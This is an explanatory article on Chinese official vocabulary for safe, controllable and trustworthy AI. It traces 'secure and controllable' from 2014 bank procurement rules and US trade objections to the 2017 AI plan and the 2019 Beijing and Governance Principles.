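# Chinese official vocabularies of trustworthy, controllable and people-centered AI

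## What do these words mean, and who uses them?

Since 2017, Chinese government bodies, state think tanks and state-backed institutes have described the artificial intelligence (AI) they want with a small set of words: safe or secure, reliable, controllable, trustworthy and people-centered. Xi Jinping uses some of them in speeches on technology. Regulators write them into rules for online services, and engineers write them into standards and research papers. Though the words look plain in English, most of them were used in Chinese computing or politics before anyone applied them to AI. Two officials may use the same word to mean different things. For example, one may mean that a program does not fail, and the other that the public stays calm.

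Most of the difficulty with these words is in one short clause of the Governance Principles for AI, a set of eight principles that a committee of experts under China's science ministry issued in June 2019. In the preamble, the committee asked everyone involved in AI to follow the principles in order to "ensure that AI is safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", as translated in *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. In the Chinese original, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the clause reads 确保人工智能安全可靠可控 (quebao rengong zhineng anquan kekao kekong).

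Quebao means "ensure" and rengong zhineng means "artificial intelligence". Three adjectives follow, with no "and" between them. Anquan (安全) covers both "safe" and "secure". Kekao (可靠), "reliable", combines ke ("can" or "worth") with kao ("lean on"). Kekong (可控), "controllable", combines the same ke with kong ("control"). The committee did not specify in this clause who does the controlling. It addressed the full sentence to "various parties related to AI development", which could include a programmer, a company or a ministry. It also did not specify whether what is controlled is a single system, the supply of the technology or its effects on society.

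### The five terms

| Term | Characters | Literal sense | Usual English |
|---|---|---|---|
| anquan | 安全 | free from danger | safe, secure; safety, security |
| kekong | 可控 | open to control | controllable |
| kexin | 可信 | worthy of belief | trustworthy; "trusted" in computer security |
| yi ren wei ben | 以人为本 | taking people as the root | people-centered, human-centered, people-oriented |
| shikong | 失控 | to lose control | loss of control, out of control |

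Anquan causes the most trouble because it can mean either safety or security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), explains to fellow Chinese engineers that in English, safety is mainly about whether a system will harm the people and things around it, while security is about whether something around the system will harm it. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker gets past the signature check on a software update and changes the thresholds at which the car reacts to what it senses. This security failure invalidates the safety claim. If the review papers mention only an "anquan problem", Zhao argues, a reviewer may recheck the hazard analysis and never ask how the makers protect their updates. Zhao proposes keeping anquan for safety and using anbao (安保), a word that Chinese diplomats already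 use for the protection of staff and projects, for security. The proposal dates from May 2026 and would not change the names of existing laws and standards, so the double meaning will persist for some time.

In policy texts, anquan has a broader meaning. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that it can refer to extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models, or "content security", which means keeping politically sensitive material out of a system's output. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not show which is meant. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese firms signed a pledge with rengong zhineng anquan ("AI safety") in its title. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites the pledge as a case where foreign readers assumed more agreement than there was.

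Kekong has at least one careful definition. In August 2024 a working group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published a glossary, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果*, which lists "human control" as another name for controllability. Under this definition, people must be able to guide, supervise, interrupt and shut down an AI system, and must bear final responsibility for it. But the group was writing largely about weapons, where the pressing question is whether a commander can stop the machine, and no ministry has to adopt a university glossary. In the older compound zizhu kekong (自主可控), "indigenous and controllable", kekong refers to whether China can make and maintain a technology without foreign suppliers.

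Kexin has been used in computer security for the "trusted" in "trusted computing". Its longer form, kexinlai (可信赖), is closer to everyday "trustworthy". The English edition of the glossary, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), uses "trustworthy" for the long form and "credibly" for an adverbial use of the short one. The terms overlap in the group's entry on trustworthy AI, which opens with a "people-centered approach", lists transparency, reliability and other properties of a good system, and ends with AI that always remains under human control.

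The meaning of yi ren wei ben depends on ren (人), which can mean a person, people or human beings in general. Writers in Chinese don't have to specify which, so the phrase can give priority to the individual user, the population as its government sees it, or humanity as opposed to machines.

Shikong shares its second character with kekong and means nearly the opposite. In ordinary Chinese, a skidding car is shikong. In writing on AI, the word covers both a system that stops following human rules or wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. The idea can also appear without the word. China's 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons, which the CISS group summarises, lists among the features of an unacceptable weapon that nobody can stop it after launch and that, by learning, it goes beyond what humans expected.

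### Why officials repeat themselves

The Communist Party's fixed phrases, called tifa (提法, roughly "formulation"), carry more weight in Chinese politics than a newcomer may expect. In China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012), the journalist Qian Gang describes them as political signposts that the Party never uses carelessly, and argues that even a very small change in wording can reflect a political shift.

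*Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a RAND report (Wang 2025), describes how the Party adopts official phrases. Leaders and drafting teams argue over a phrase in internal channels. Once they agree, Party media publish it, and lower-level officials show their loyalty by repeating it verbatim, a practice called biaotai (表态). Someone who leaves it out or prefers another phrase may be resisting the policy. In 2013, for example, Party leaders changed their description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and Party outlets explained the change as a substantive correction.

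Repetition is much weaker evidence. An official who repeats the leader's formula shows obedience, but this may reveal nothing about what the formula requires. Counting words does not help either. Wang's example is anquan, which appeared 54 times in the 2017 Party Congress report and 91 times in the 2022 report. Some analysts inferred that security had become more important relative to other priorities, which Wang considers a mistake. A phrase's significance depends on where it came from, which leaders accept it and whether it has a place in the major Party documents.

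A missing phrase can mislead too. In March 2024, foreign media treated the absence of "peaceful reunification" from the premier's annual report as significant, but Xi used the phrase again within days. China Media Project took the episode as a warning against judging policy by one speech without checking more authoritative texts.

Not every term in the AI vocabulary is a tifa in this strict sense. "Safe, reliable and controllable" comes closest, because Xi used it in October 2018 and senior leaders have repeated it for years. But the announcement of the 2019 Governance Principles puts the three adjectives in a different order (anquan kekong kekao) from the preamble, which suggests that the exact wording is not fixed. Kexin ("trustworthy") is more like an engineers' term that officials have borrowed. A change from "reliable" to "trustworthy" in a technical paper should therefore count for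 less than the same change in a Central Committee decision.

### Which texts have force

The same adjective may appear in a Party decision and in a research institute's declaration, but only some of the texts that use it oblige anyone to do anything. The table ranks the types of text from most to least authoritative. The ranking combines political authority with legal force because a leadership statement in China can outrank a law in practice, even though it isn't a law itself.

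| Kind of text | Who issues it | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership statement | Xi Jinping, Central Committee | Third Plenum decision, 2024 | Sets the direction for officials and regulators |
| Law or regulation | National legislature; CAC, often with MIIT and other ministries | Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binds companies |
| National standard | Standardization authorities; TC260 drafts those on cybersecurity | GB/T 45654-2025 | Mandatory or recommended, depending on type |
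| Expert-committee principles | Science ministry's expert committee | Governance Principles, 2019 | Guidance |
| Think-tank white paper | CAICT | White Paper on Trustworthy AI, 2021 | Research and advice |
| Institute declaration | BAAI | Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Voluntary |

Party Congress reports and Central Committee decisions rank highest because the leadership approves them collectively. Wang notes that under Xi, the Party also checks that its own regulatory and policy documents agree with them. These high-level texts tend to give little detail. The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 called for a system to oversee AI safety but, as Sheehan observes, did not specify which risks the leaders had in mind.

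China still had no comprehensive AI law in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026). Legislators added a clause on AI to the revised Cybersecurity Law, but the consultancy Concordia AI found no new legal requirements in it, according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*. Most of the detailed binding rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and content regulator. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) identifies three sets as the most concrete: those on recommendation algorithms (2021), on synthetic media such as deepfakes (2022) and, then still in draft, on generative AI (2023). Developers must file information about their algorithms with a government registry and complete an anquan self-assessment. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signed the first two sets, so it too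 issues binding rules.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, defines general terms with numerical thresholds. Its standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires providers to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 90 percent of sampled model output must be free of 31 listed risks. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but it still has practical weight because its drafters meant it to support the registration and testing of public services. How much weight is uncertain. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that anyone can enforce the stricter parts in so competitive an industry (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). Other standards are binding, including the one on labels for AI-generated content,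 which Chambers lists as mandatory. TC260's "practice guides" have less force than either kind of standard, and the law firm Morrison Foerster classes them as practical guidance.

The twelve characters above come from the science ministry's expert committee, which has no regulatory powers. Its members come from universities and research institutes, and experts quoted in China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019) expected the principles to serve scientists and lawmakers as an "instructive framework". Foreign catalogues can make the principles seem more authoritative than they are. The editors of AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, mark the text as enacted by the central government in their entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. They also call the principles "aspirational", which describes their force more accurately.

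The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to MIIT, but CSET (2023) describes its "white papers" as research reports by a think tank. Unlike British white papers, they are not statements of government policy. CAICT wrote the 2021 paper on trustworthy AI with a research arm of the private e-commerce company JD. The paper makes recommendations for legislation but is not law. The Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, released in May 2019, are not law either. Both documents may show what well-connected Chinese experts thought at the time, but companies were not required to follow them.

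Phrases can move up this scale. In 2021 the expert committee included a call to keep AI "always under human control" in a set of ethical norms, which Sheehan calls soft law from a single ministry. Two years later Xi put almost the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative. The lead agency also changed. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the science ministry led AI policy from 2017 to early 2020, when the aim was rapid growth. The CAC then took over and made control of content the priority. A word that the science ministry had used for research ethics could therefore pass to an agency that mainly regulated online speech.

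### Four aims behind the words

Chinese officials and experts use this vocabulary to pursue at least four aims. The one most familiar to engineers anywhere is technical reliability. The CISS group defines a reliable system as one that works consistently toward its intended goals, withstands some malicious attacks and has a fallback when something goes badly wrong. Much of GB/T 45654-2025 has the same aim, including its requirement that providers inspect their models for backdoors.

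Political stability is an aim of the same standard, which TC260 wrote primarily for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Sheehan found that information control is a central goal of all three CAC regulations.

Zizhu kekong is the term that most clearly refers to independence from foreign suppliers, but senior leaders may also have this in mind when they speak generally of safe, reliable and controllable AI. When they used that phrase in the years before 2021, Sheehan thought the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology more than the technical safety of the systems.

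Human control of very capable AI is the aim closest to what English-speaking researchers usually call AI safety. It had a small place in the vocabulary as early as 2019, when the Governance Principles ended with a commitment to keep studying the risks of more advanced AI.

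## Where did "secure and controllable" come from?

"Secure and controllable" (anquan kekong, 安全可控) began as a requirement for equipment that China bought from others. Officials and engineers applied it to the routers, servers, databases and operating systems, many of them American, in the country's networks. Graham Webster of Yale Law School writes in The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) that the phrase had been in use for at least five years by 2013. The State Council applied it to AI in 2017.

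### Fear of foreign equipment

In 2012 the US House Intelligence Committee warned that network hardware from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE could be used for Chinese spying. Chinese commentators argued that, by the same reasoning, Cisco's machines, Qualcomm's chips and Microsoft's operating systems could be used to spy for Washington, and Chinese networks ran on all three. They called eight American companies the "Eight Guardian Warriors" (八大金刚) and compared them to the eight foreign armies that occupied Beijing in 1900. Some people spoke of a "de-Cisco-ization" campaign.

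At that point the fear rested mostly on analogy. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began leaking documents about American surveillance. They showed that US spy agencies had planted code in exported American technology to watch targets overseas, according to Reuters' *US questions China at WTO on banking technology restrictions* (2015). The first leaks appeared the same week that President Obama met Xi Jinping in California to complain about Chinese theft of American commercial secrets. Both governments were now talking about "cybersecurity", but the Americans were concerned about unfair competition and the Chinese about depending on a possible enemy's machines.

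Xi became chair of a new leading group on cybersecurity in early 2014, with the CAC as its office. On 22 May the CAC announced that it would set up a system of security reviews. Ma Ning's article on the purpose of these reviews, *国家网络安全审查制度的保障功能及其实现路径*, reproduces the announcement. Reviewers would check the "security and controllability" of important technology in systems that affect national security or the public interest. They were to stop suppliers from illegally controlling, interfering with or interrupting users' systems, and from illegally collecting, storing, processing or using information about them.

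This gives "controllable" a fairly clear meaning, namely that only the buyer can control the product after the sale. The danger is that the supplier keeps some control, for example through a backdoor or a remote update. An American bank or government agency could want the same protection when buying a Chinese router.

### The banking rules of 2014

The first detailed requirements were for banks. On 3 September 2014, the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) and three other bodies issued a guiding opinion, Circular 39. Two of those bodies, the science ministry and MIIT, later helped shape AI policy.

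KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), a guide for the banks that had to comply, explains the circular's definition. A technology had to meet the bank's ordinary information-security needs, such as encryption and access control. The bank also had to be able to control three kinds of risk:

- Technology risk comes from using the system at all, and the bank had to understand the system well enough to identify and manage it.
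- Outsourcing risk is that the bank loses its own know-how to a contractor, and then suffers an interruption or a leak.
- Supply-chain risk is that maintenance, upgrades or support stop, because a supplier withdraws or because someone else owns the intellectual property.

Under this definition, the bank controls a set of risks, and its supplier does not have to be Chinese. But KPMG also describes the circular's overall objective as speeding up the "localisation" of banking technology, and says one of the policy's aims is that core technologies should not depend on outsiders.

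The CBRC set a target for secure and controllable technology to make up 75 percent of the technology banks used by 2019, rising by at least 15 percent a year from 2015. Banks also had to spend at least 5 percent of their annual technology budgets on research into it.

The demands that alarmed foreign companies came in a second document, Circular 317, of 26 December 2014. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons locates them in the appendix to these December guidelines, though later accounts often attribute them to the September opinion. In the appendix, the CBRC and MIIT divided banking technology into 10 categories and 68 subcategories, from network equipment to technical services, and set separate requirements for each. For some products, Chinese citizens or institutions had to own or control the intellectual property. For some, the supplier had to file its source code, the human-readable text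 of a program, with the CBRC. Suppliers generally needed research and service centres in China, and their supply chains had to be "controllable", which the firm thought might mean more local suppliers. The China Project adds that the rules called for encryption methods certified by the Chinese government.

If a bank kept its accounts on an American mainframe, its engineers could not read the operating system's source code and might have to wait for the manufacturer when something failed. KPMG describes such closed systems as a main target of the policy. The CBRC wanted banks to start with easier products, such as network and storage devices, and to move gradually from large proprietary machines to clusters of ordinary servers running open-source software. Each bank also had to report how many devices it had, who made them and which country the makers came from. The question about country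 suggests that the regulator was interested in more than whether the equipment was safe.

The CBRC softened the rules within weeks. On 12 February 2015 it told banks that the source-code requirement was negotiable and that it would consult the market before applying the requirement. Suppliers of bundled software could show a certificate of ownership or origin without sharing their intellectual property. Banks did not necessarily have to consider a product's nationality. Foreign companies could qualify by sharing core know-how or developing products jointly with Chinese partners, though for many of them this was not much of a concession.

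### The United States asks what "controllable" means

European business associations asked the European Commission on 25 February 2015 to have the rules suspended. In their letter, BusinessEurope's *Chinese regulation regarding the deployment of ICT technology in the banking sector* (2015), they objected to intrusive testing, Chinese encryption algorithms, limits on sending data abroad and the filing of source code. They also complained that the Chinese government had not published all the implementing requirements, although they expected these to apply from March. They thought the rules could be "a disguise to support local industry". Two days later the US Trade Representative, Michael Froman, objected that American suppliers would have to hand over sensitive technology and intellectual property, as the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Issues* (2015) records.

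In late March the United States submitted a list of written questions about the rules to the World Trade Organization (WTO), a step short of a formal legal dispute. In the title, which the Taiwanese trade-law newsletter 經貿法訊 (2015) cites, the United States called the rules a "Local Content Requirement". It asked, among other things, "Could China explain what 'controllable' means?"

The Americans also asked whether "indigenous" meant that Chinese nationals had to write most of the code, that the code had to be written on Chinese territory, or that the copyright had to be Chinese. They then asked whether China ruled out the possibility that foreign technology might sometimes be more secure. This last question challenged the weakest part of the Chinese case, because a country worried about hidden access should want the product that best resists it, and that product may not be Chinese-owned.

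Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions* (2015) lists four WTO agreements that officials in Washington said the rules might breach, on technical barriers, goods, services and investment. In April the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, met Premier Li Keqiang, and the Chinese government soon announced that it would suspend the rules. In a statement quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, the CBRC said that Chinese agencies were revising the guidelines, but it maintained that promoting information security in banking was "completely necessary".

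The WTO never ruled on the questions, so the episode didn't produce an authoritative definition. During 2015, however, China committed to banking rules that did not discriminate by nationality and agreed that Chinese banks could buy technology from any country, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *2015 Report to Congress China WTO Compliance* (2015).

The phrase nevertheless kept spreading. In September 2015 the State Council published a big data plan that set 2020 as the target date for secure and controllable products in critical departments. The insurance regulator put the phrase into draft rules in October, and the United States raised more questions at the WTO.

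### From bank purchases to national law

While the banking rules were suspended, the legislature passed the National Security Law of 1 July 2015, which made it a national task to achieve "secure and controllable" core network technologies, critical infrastructure and important information systems and data. The law also provided for security reviews of network products and services. The term "controllable" had moved from one industry's purchasing rules into a national security statute, but it was still undefined.

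The Cybersecurity Law followed on 7 November 2016 and took effect on 1 June 2017. It called for promoting "secure and trustworthy" (anquan kexin, 安全可信) products, so kexin (trustworthy) and kekong (controllable) were already used in closely related contexts before either became common in writing on AI. The law's main requirement was that operators of "critical information infrastructure", in sectors such as energy, transport, water and finance, pass a review when buying network products or services that might affect national security. The legislature left the contents of the review to regulators.

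The CAC published draft rules for it on 4 February 2017, with "secure and controllable" as the standard. Inside Privacy, a law blog, describes the risks that the CAC listed under this heading. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Risk in the February 2017 draft | Example | In the May 2014 announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone unlawfully controls, interferes with or interrupts the product | A hidden account lets an outsider shut down a power company's servers | Yes |
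| Problems in development, delivery or technical support | Someone tampers with a part before delivery, or the maker stops issuing repairs | No |
| The supplier unlawfully collects, stores, processes or uses users' data | A database program sends customer records to its maker | Yes |
| The supplier exploits users' dependence to compete unfairly or harm them | A bank cannot leave a system, so the maker forces an expensive upgrade on it | No |
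| Other possible harm to national security or the public interest | Left open | No |

Any large buyer of technology would recognise the first four problems, and three of them directly concern the supplier's conduct. The fourth is closer to competition law than to computer security, because a supplier could pass every technical test and still fail if its customers depended on it too much. This made commercial success a possible security problem for companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, whose products were hard to replace.

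Unlike the other four, the fifth item sets no test that a supplier could prepare for. The CAC released the final rules on 2 May 2017 and kept all five items. It dropped "unfair competition" from the fourth and "public interest" from the fifth, but the fifth still covered other risks to national security, which kept the standard open. Triolo, Sacks and colleagues conclude in *China's Cybersecurity Law One Year On* that this wording let the government interpret the scope of reviews however it wanted. They also report that the full assessment criteria were still unknown in late 2017, and that the responsible office had so far reviewed only a few foreign products, informally.

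The reviewers' methods were more concrete than their standard. They could test a product in a laboratory, inspect a site, monitor a service online and check a supplier's background. Under the draft, government agencies, Party bodies and companies in key sectors could not buy anything that had failed the review.

### Did "controllable" mean Chinese-made?

An older phrase in Chinese technology policy, zizhu kekong (自主可控), is more openly linked to domestic production. Zizhu means roughly "deciding for oneself". Translators have rendered the related slogan zizhu chuangxin as "indigenous", "independent" and "self-directed" innovation, and China Leadership Monitor traces the variety to competing understandings of zizhu in China. The choice matters because a bank with its own expert staff and three competing foreign suppliers could be "self-directed" in its use of technology without the technology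 being "indigenous".

In November 2016, four days after the Cybersecurity Law was adopted, Zhao Zeliang, the head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, spoke about the new law. According to USITO's *CAC Speaks About PRC Cybersecurity Law*, a notice from an American technology industry group in Beijing, he equated "secure and reliable", "secure and trustworthy" and "indigenous and controllable". He said all three terms applied only to companies, products and services that would go into critical infrastructure and might affect national security. He denied that the terms or the review were meant as trade barriers, and said the Chinese market was completely open and treated foreign and domestic products equally.

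The three terms in USITO's account do not include "secure and controllable", but two months earlier Zhao Zeliang had explained "security and controllability" as protection against suppliers who seize control of systems or misuse data. His wording was almost the same as that of the May 2014 announcement. According to USITO's *Zhao Zeliang's Thoughts on Cybersecurity Review Regime*, he gave the Snowden leaks as the reason for the reviews and said the reviews targeted no particular country.

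Foreign companies did not believe the denial. In August 2016, 46 business groups had told Li Keqiang in a letter that the draft law would create barriers to entry. After Zhao Zeliang's remarks, USITO still objected that the rules were extremely broad and that mostly Chinese officials and local firms were writing them behind closed doors. In an earlier letter, published by USCIB (2015), a group of global business associations said the banking guidelines required technology that was "secure and controllable" or else Chinese-developed or Chinese-controlled. They also argued that banks already have every reason to secure their systems and can choose their own equipment.

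The bluntest evidence against Zhao Zeliang's account came from inside the government. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations cited a document in which an engineer at the Ministry of Public Security explained that the real trend was to replace foreign products with Chinese ones, "but it can't be written that way, so one calls it independent and controllable." This is only one engineer, who doesn't set policy and whose candour Segal himself thought unusual, but the explanation agrees with the localisation aim in Circular 39, which four government bodies signed. If the three terms meant the same thing, as Zhao maintained, foreign suppliers had reason to think the engineer's explanation applied to all of them.

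Security may still have been a real concern. In his April 2016 *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, Xi told officials that "the fact that core technology is controlled by others is our greatest hidden danger", in the translation Segal quotes. On this view, dependence is itself the threat, even if no supplier has done anything wrong yet. Chinese ownership of the intellectual property therefore serves a purpose that inspection cannot. Microsoft already let some governments examine its source code at "Transparency Centers". Such a visit may reveal a backdoor, but it can't stop a foreign government from ordering the company to end its support.

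In 2018 the US Commerce Department cut ZTE off from American components. Webster (2018), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argued that the decision strengthened the Chinese belief in domestic components. Webster saw two motives behind China's policy, fear of an adversary and a wish to move its industry into more valuable products. Together, Webster thought, they were too strong for foreign pressure to stop.

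Chinese experts also disagreed about what the reviews should do. Ma Ning warned that using them to retaliate would reduce them to a "policy tool" and solve none of China's security problems. Wang Xiaofeng, a scholar of US–China relations at Fudan University, accepted that cybersecurity rules often contain trade restrictions and can provoke retaliation. DigiChina's *Beyond the Worst-Case Assumptions on China's Cybersecurity Law* (2017) describes a similar argument over data transfers. A research institute under the public security ministry had published a Chinese translation of an American complaint to the WTO along with its own response, and companies planning to expand abroad had reasons to oppose heavy restrictions.

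It seems more likely that "controllable" covered both aims and that officials had little reason to separate them. A Chinese-made database reduced the risk of American sabotage and gave a Chinese company a customer. Zhao Zeliang's description of the risks fits the text of the review rules. His claim of equal treatment is much harder to accept, because the earlier banking rules had counted domestic ownership towards controllability and the new rules allowed reviewers to do so again.

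### The phrase moves to AI

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, seven weeks after the Cybersecurity Law took effect. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) uses versions of "secure and controllable" in three places, applied to different things.

In the opening survey, the State Council warned that AI could disrupt employment, law, privacy and international relations, with effects on economic security and social stability. It said officials should therefore reduce the risks and "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". In the section on overall requirements, it wanted China to lead in theory and occupy the "commanding heights" of technology while making sure that "applications are secure and controllable". In a section on supervision,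 it told officials to watch AI's effects on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, and to keep AI's development within "the sphere of secure and controllable". The Chinese text uses anquan in all three passages, which the translators rendered as "safe" once and "secure" twice.

None of the three passages mentions foreign suppliers. They include a discussion of unemployment, where readers who knew the phrase only from the banking dispute would have expected a demand for Chinese ownership. The State Council did worry about dependence, and elsewhere in the plan it listed high-end chips, core algorithms and key equipment among China's weaknesses. It also encouraged foreign AI companies to open research centres in China.

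Xi used the longer version the following year, when the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, held a study session on AI on 31 October 2018. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, he told members to assess and guard against AI's potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and "ensure that AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable" (确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控). The adjectives are the same as in the opening of the 2017 plan, but the State Council had applied them to the development of AI, while Xi applied them to AI itself. The difference is minor, though it brought the wording closer to a property that an engineer might try to build.

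In the same speech, Xi told officials to keep the key core technologies of AI firmly in China's own hands. He said this while discussing research, and used the three adjectives while discussing risk. Sheehan's view that leaders in these years mainly had national security and sovereign control in mind is still plausible, since Xi named national security in the same sentence as the formula. But Xi addressed technological independence separately, so he must have meant the formula to cover something more, which he did not specify.

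### When the product learns

Most of the risks in the 2017 review rules apply to AI without much change, so a regulator could review an AI product under the same headings. An attacker can take over a model or corrupt it. A chip supplier can stop deliveries, a chatbot company can misuse what its customers type, and a business can come to depend on a model it cannot replace.

The CAC's list covers unlawful control and unlawful use of data, so it is hard to apply when nobody has broken the law. Suppose a Chinese bank trains its own model to decide who gets a loan. It owns the intellectual property, holds the source code and employs the engineers. By the standards of 2014, this system is about as controllable as technology can be. Yet the source code mostly describes how to train and run the model. The model's decisions depend on a large set of numbers that were adjusted during training to fit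 past loans, and an engineer could read all of them and still not know which applicants it will refuse. If the model starts turning down sound businesses in one province, the bank can't fix the problem by removing an intruder or replacing a foreign supplier.

Ownership is therefore no longer a good substitute for control. It still helps, because an owner can inspect, retrain or switch off the model, while a customer who rents access from abroad may only be able to stop using it. But the owner also has to find out how the model behaves, which requires different tests from those in Circular 317.

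The State Council had begun to describe such tests in 2017. It called for supervising the whole process, from the design of an algorithm to the results of its use, and for holding designers accountable. Officials were to evaluate AI systems for complexity, uncertainty and interpretability (how far people can understand why a system acts as it does) and to build platforms for testing them. None of this depends on where a product comes from. But it was only a programme of work, with no thresholds or methods, so an engineer could not have used it to decide whether the bank's model passed. Two years later, the science ministry's committee took up the same properties in the fifth of its Governance Principles, under the heading anquan kekong.

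It also became less clear who was supposed to be in control. Under the banking rules it was the bank, and under the review rules it was the user of a product. Neither can control "the development of AI" or its effects on employment. Only a government could attempt that, and the State Council's use of the phrase gave officials a reason to supervise companies whose products were entirely Chinese.

Zizhu also acquired a second meaning. In zizhu kekong, it means that China, or a Chinese organisation, decides for itself. But zizhu is also the ordinary Chinese word for "autonomous", and the 2017 plan uses it for "autonomous intelligent systems", in which the machine decides. More zizhu in the first sense was supposed to give China more control, whereas more in the second sense can leave people with less control.

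American limits on chip sales made the supplier problem more pressing. In *人工智能治理中的技术自主权* (2025), Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar at Beihang University, argues that sovereignty over networks should extend to a right of "technological autonomy" in AI, including a right to take countermeasures. Regulators have also linked AI security with dependence on foreign suppliers. In September 2025 Wang Lihong, the deputy head of the CAC bureau that Zhao Zeliang had once led, outlined measures for AI security at a forum in Kunming. In the same remarks, Wang called for less reliance on imported high-performance chips and core software frameworks, according to MLex's *China calls for independence in AI chips, frameworks amid US curbs* (2025).

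## What did the AI principles of 2019 and 2021 say?

In October 2018 Xi called for AI that is safe/secure, reliable and controllable, but he didn't specify what an engineer would have to build. Chinese experts gave more detail in three sets of principles over the next three years. BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. The science ministry's expert committee issued its Governance Principles in June 2019 and its Ethical Norms in September 2021. A company could ignore all three without penalty, but in 2026 ten government departments put a phrase from the Ethical Norms into binding rules on ethics review.

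### The Beijing AI Principles

BAAI opened in 2018 and launched its principles on 25 May 2019. Its partners in the launch were Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). The league's members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) describes these companies as endorsers. But the list of endorsers published with the full text, in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, names the league but not the companies, so it is unclear whether the companies themselves promised to follow the principles.

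The Beijing AI Principles were almost certainly released on 25 May 2019, since Xinhua reported the launch on 26 May. TechNode gives the date as 28 May, as does a German data-protection journal that reprinted the text as *Beijing AI Principles* (2019). The journal's opening sentence is almost identical to TechNode's, so it probably isn't independent evidence.

The lead drafter was Zeng Yi (Yi Zeng in English word order), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng's team wrote 15 principles in three groups:

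| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Do good; for humanity; be responsible; control risks; be ethical; be diverse and inclusive; open and share |
| Use | Use wisely and properly; informed consent; education and training |
| Governance | Optimizing employment; harmony and cooperation; adaptation and moderation; subdivision and implementation; long-term planning |

Controllability comes under "control risks". The drafters wanted developers to keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of their systems, where robustness means that a system keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions. These improvements were meant to protect the data, the system and its surroundings. In English, the drafters wrote "security" for the data, "safety and security" for the system and "safety" for the surroundings. This roughly matches the distinction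 that engineers such as Zhao want Chinese writers to make between safety and security, which are both called anquan in Chinese.

The word "trustworthy" appears under a separate principle, "be ethical". Developers might make a system trustworthy by making it fairer, more transparent, easier to explain and predict, and easier for others to trace, audit and hold to account. This list doesn't include controllability. The Beijing principles therefore treat controllability mainly as a matter of managing risk, and trustworthiness more as a matter of treating people fairly and letting others check the system.

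The principles list "control risks" under research, so most of the work of control falls to developers. Users should also know enough to make a system "operate according to its design", and they should be able to withdraw their data or leave a service when something unexpected happens.

### Why Zeng's team named superintelligence

The fifteenth principle, "long-term planning", encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". Augmented intelligence means human abilities extended by machines, and superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human. The principle adds that "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI will always benefit society and nature. It does not suggest a limit on research, a test or a warning sign. The subject was still unusual enough that TechNode singled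 it out when comparing the Beijing text favourably with the OECD's AI principles, released three days before the Beijing launch.

The best guide to Zeng's reasons is an earlier paper, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), from a project Zeng started to compare AI principles from around the world. The paper reports that most of the principles it compared left out AGI and superintelligence, although such principles should be fairly long-term. It argues for including both topics because early planning lets people prepare for potential risks. Five months later, Zeng's team included them in its own document.

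The same paper also criticises other principles for being mainly "human-centered". It recommends "harmonious" principles that treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". Zeng developed this idea in slides for a November 2020 talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng 2020). One diagram shows machines becoming more like humans while humans become more like machines, with AGI, superintelligence and augmented intelligence where the two developments meet. This probably explains why the Beijing clause includes augmented intelligence, which otherwise looks out of place beside AGI and superintelligence. Zeng seems to have been thinking about how people and advanced AI could live together, as well as how people could keep AI under control.

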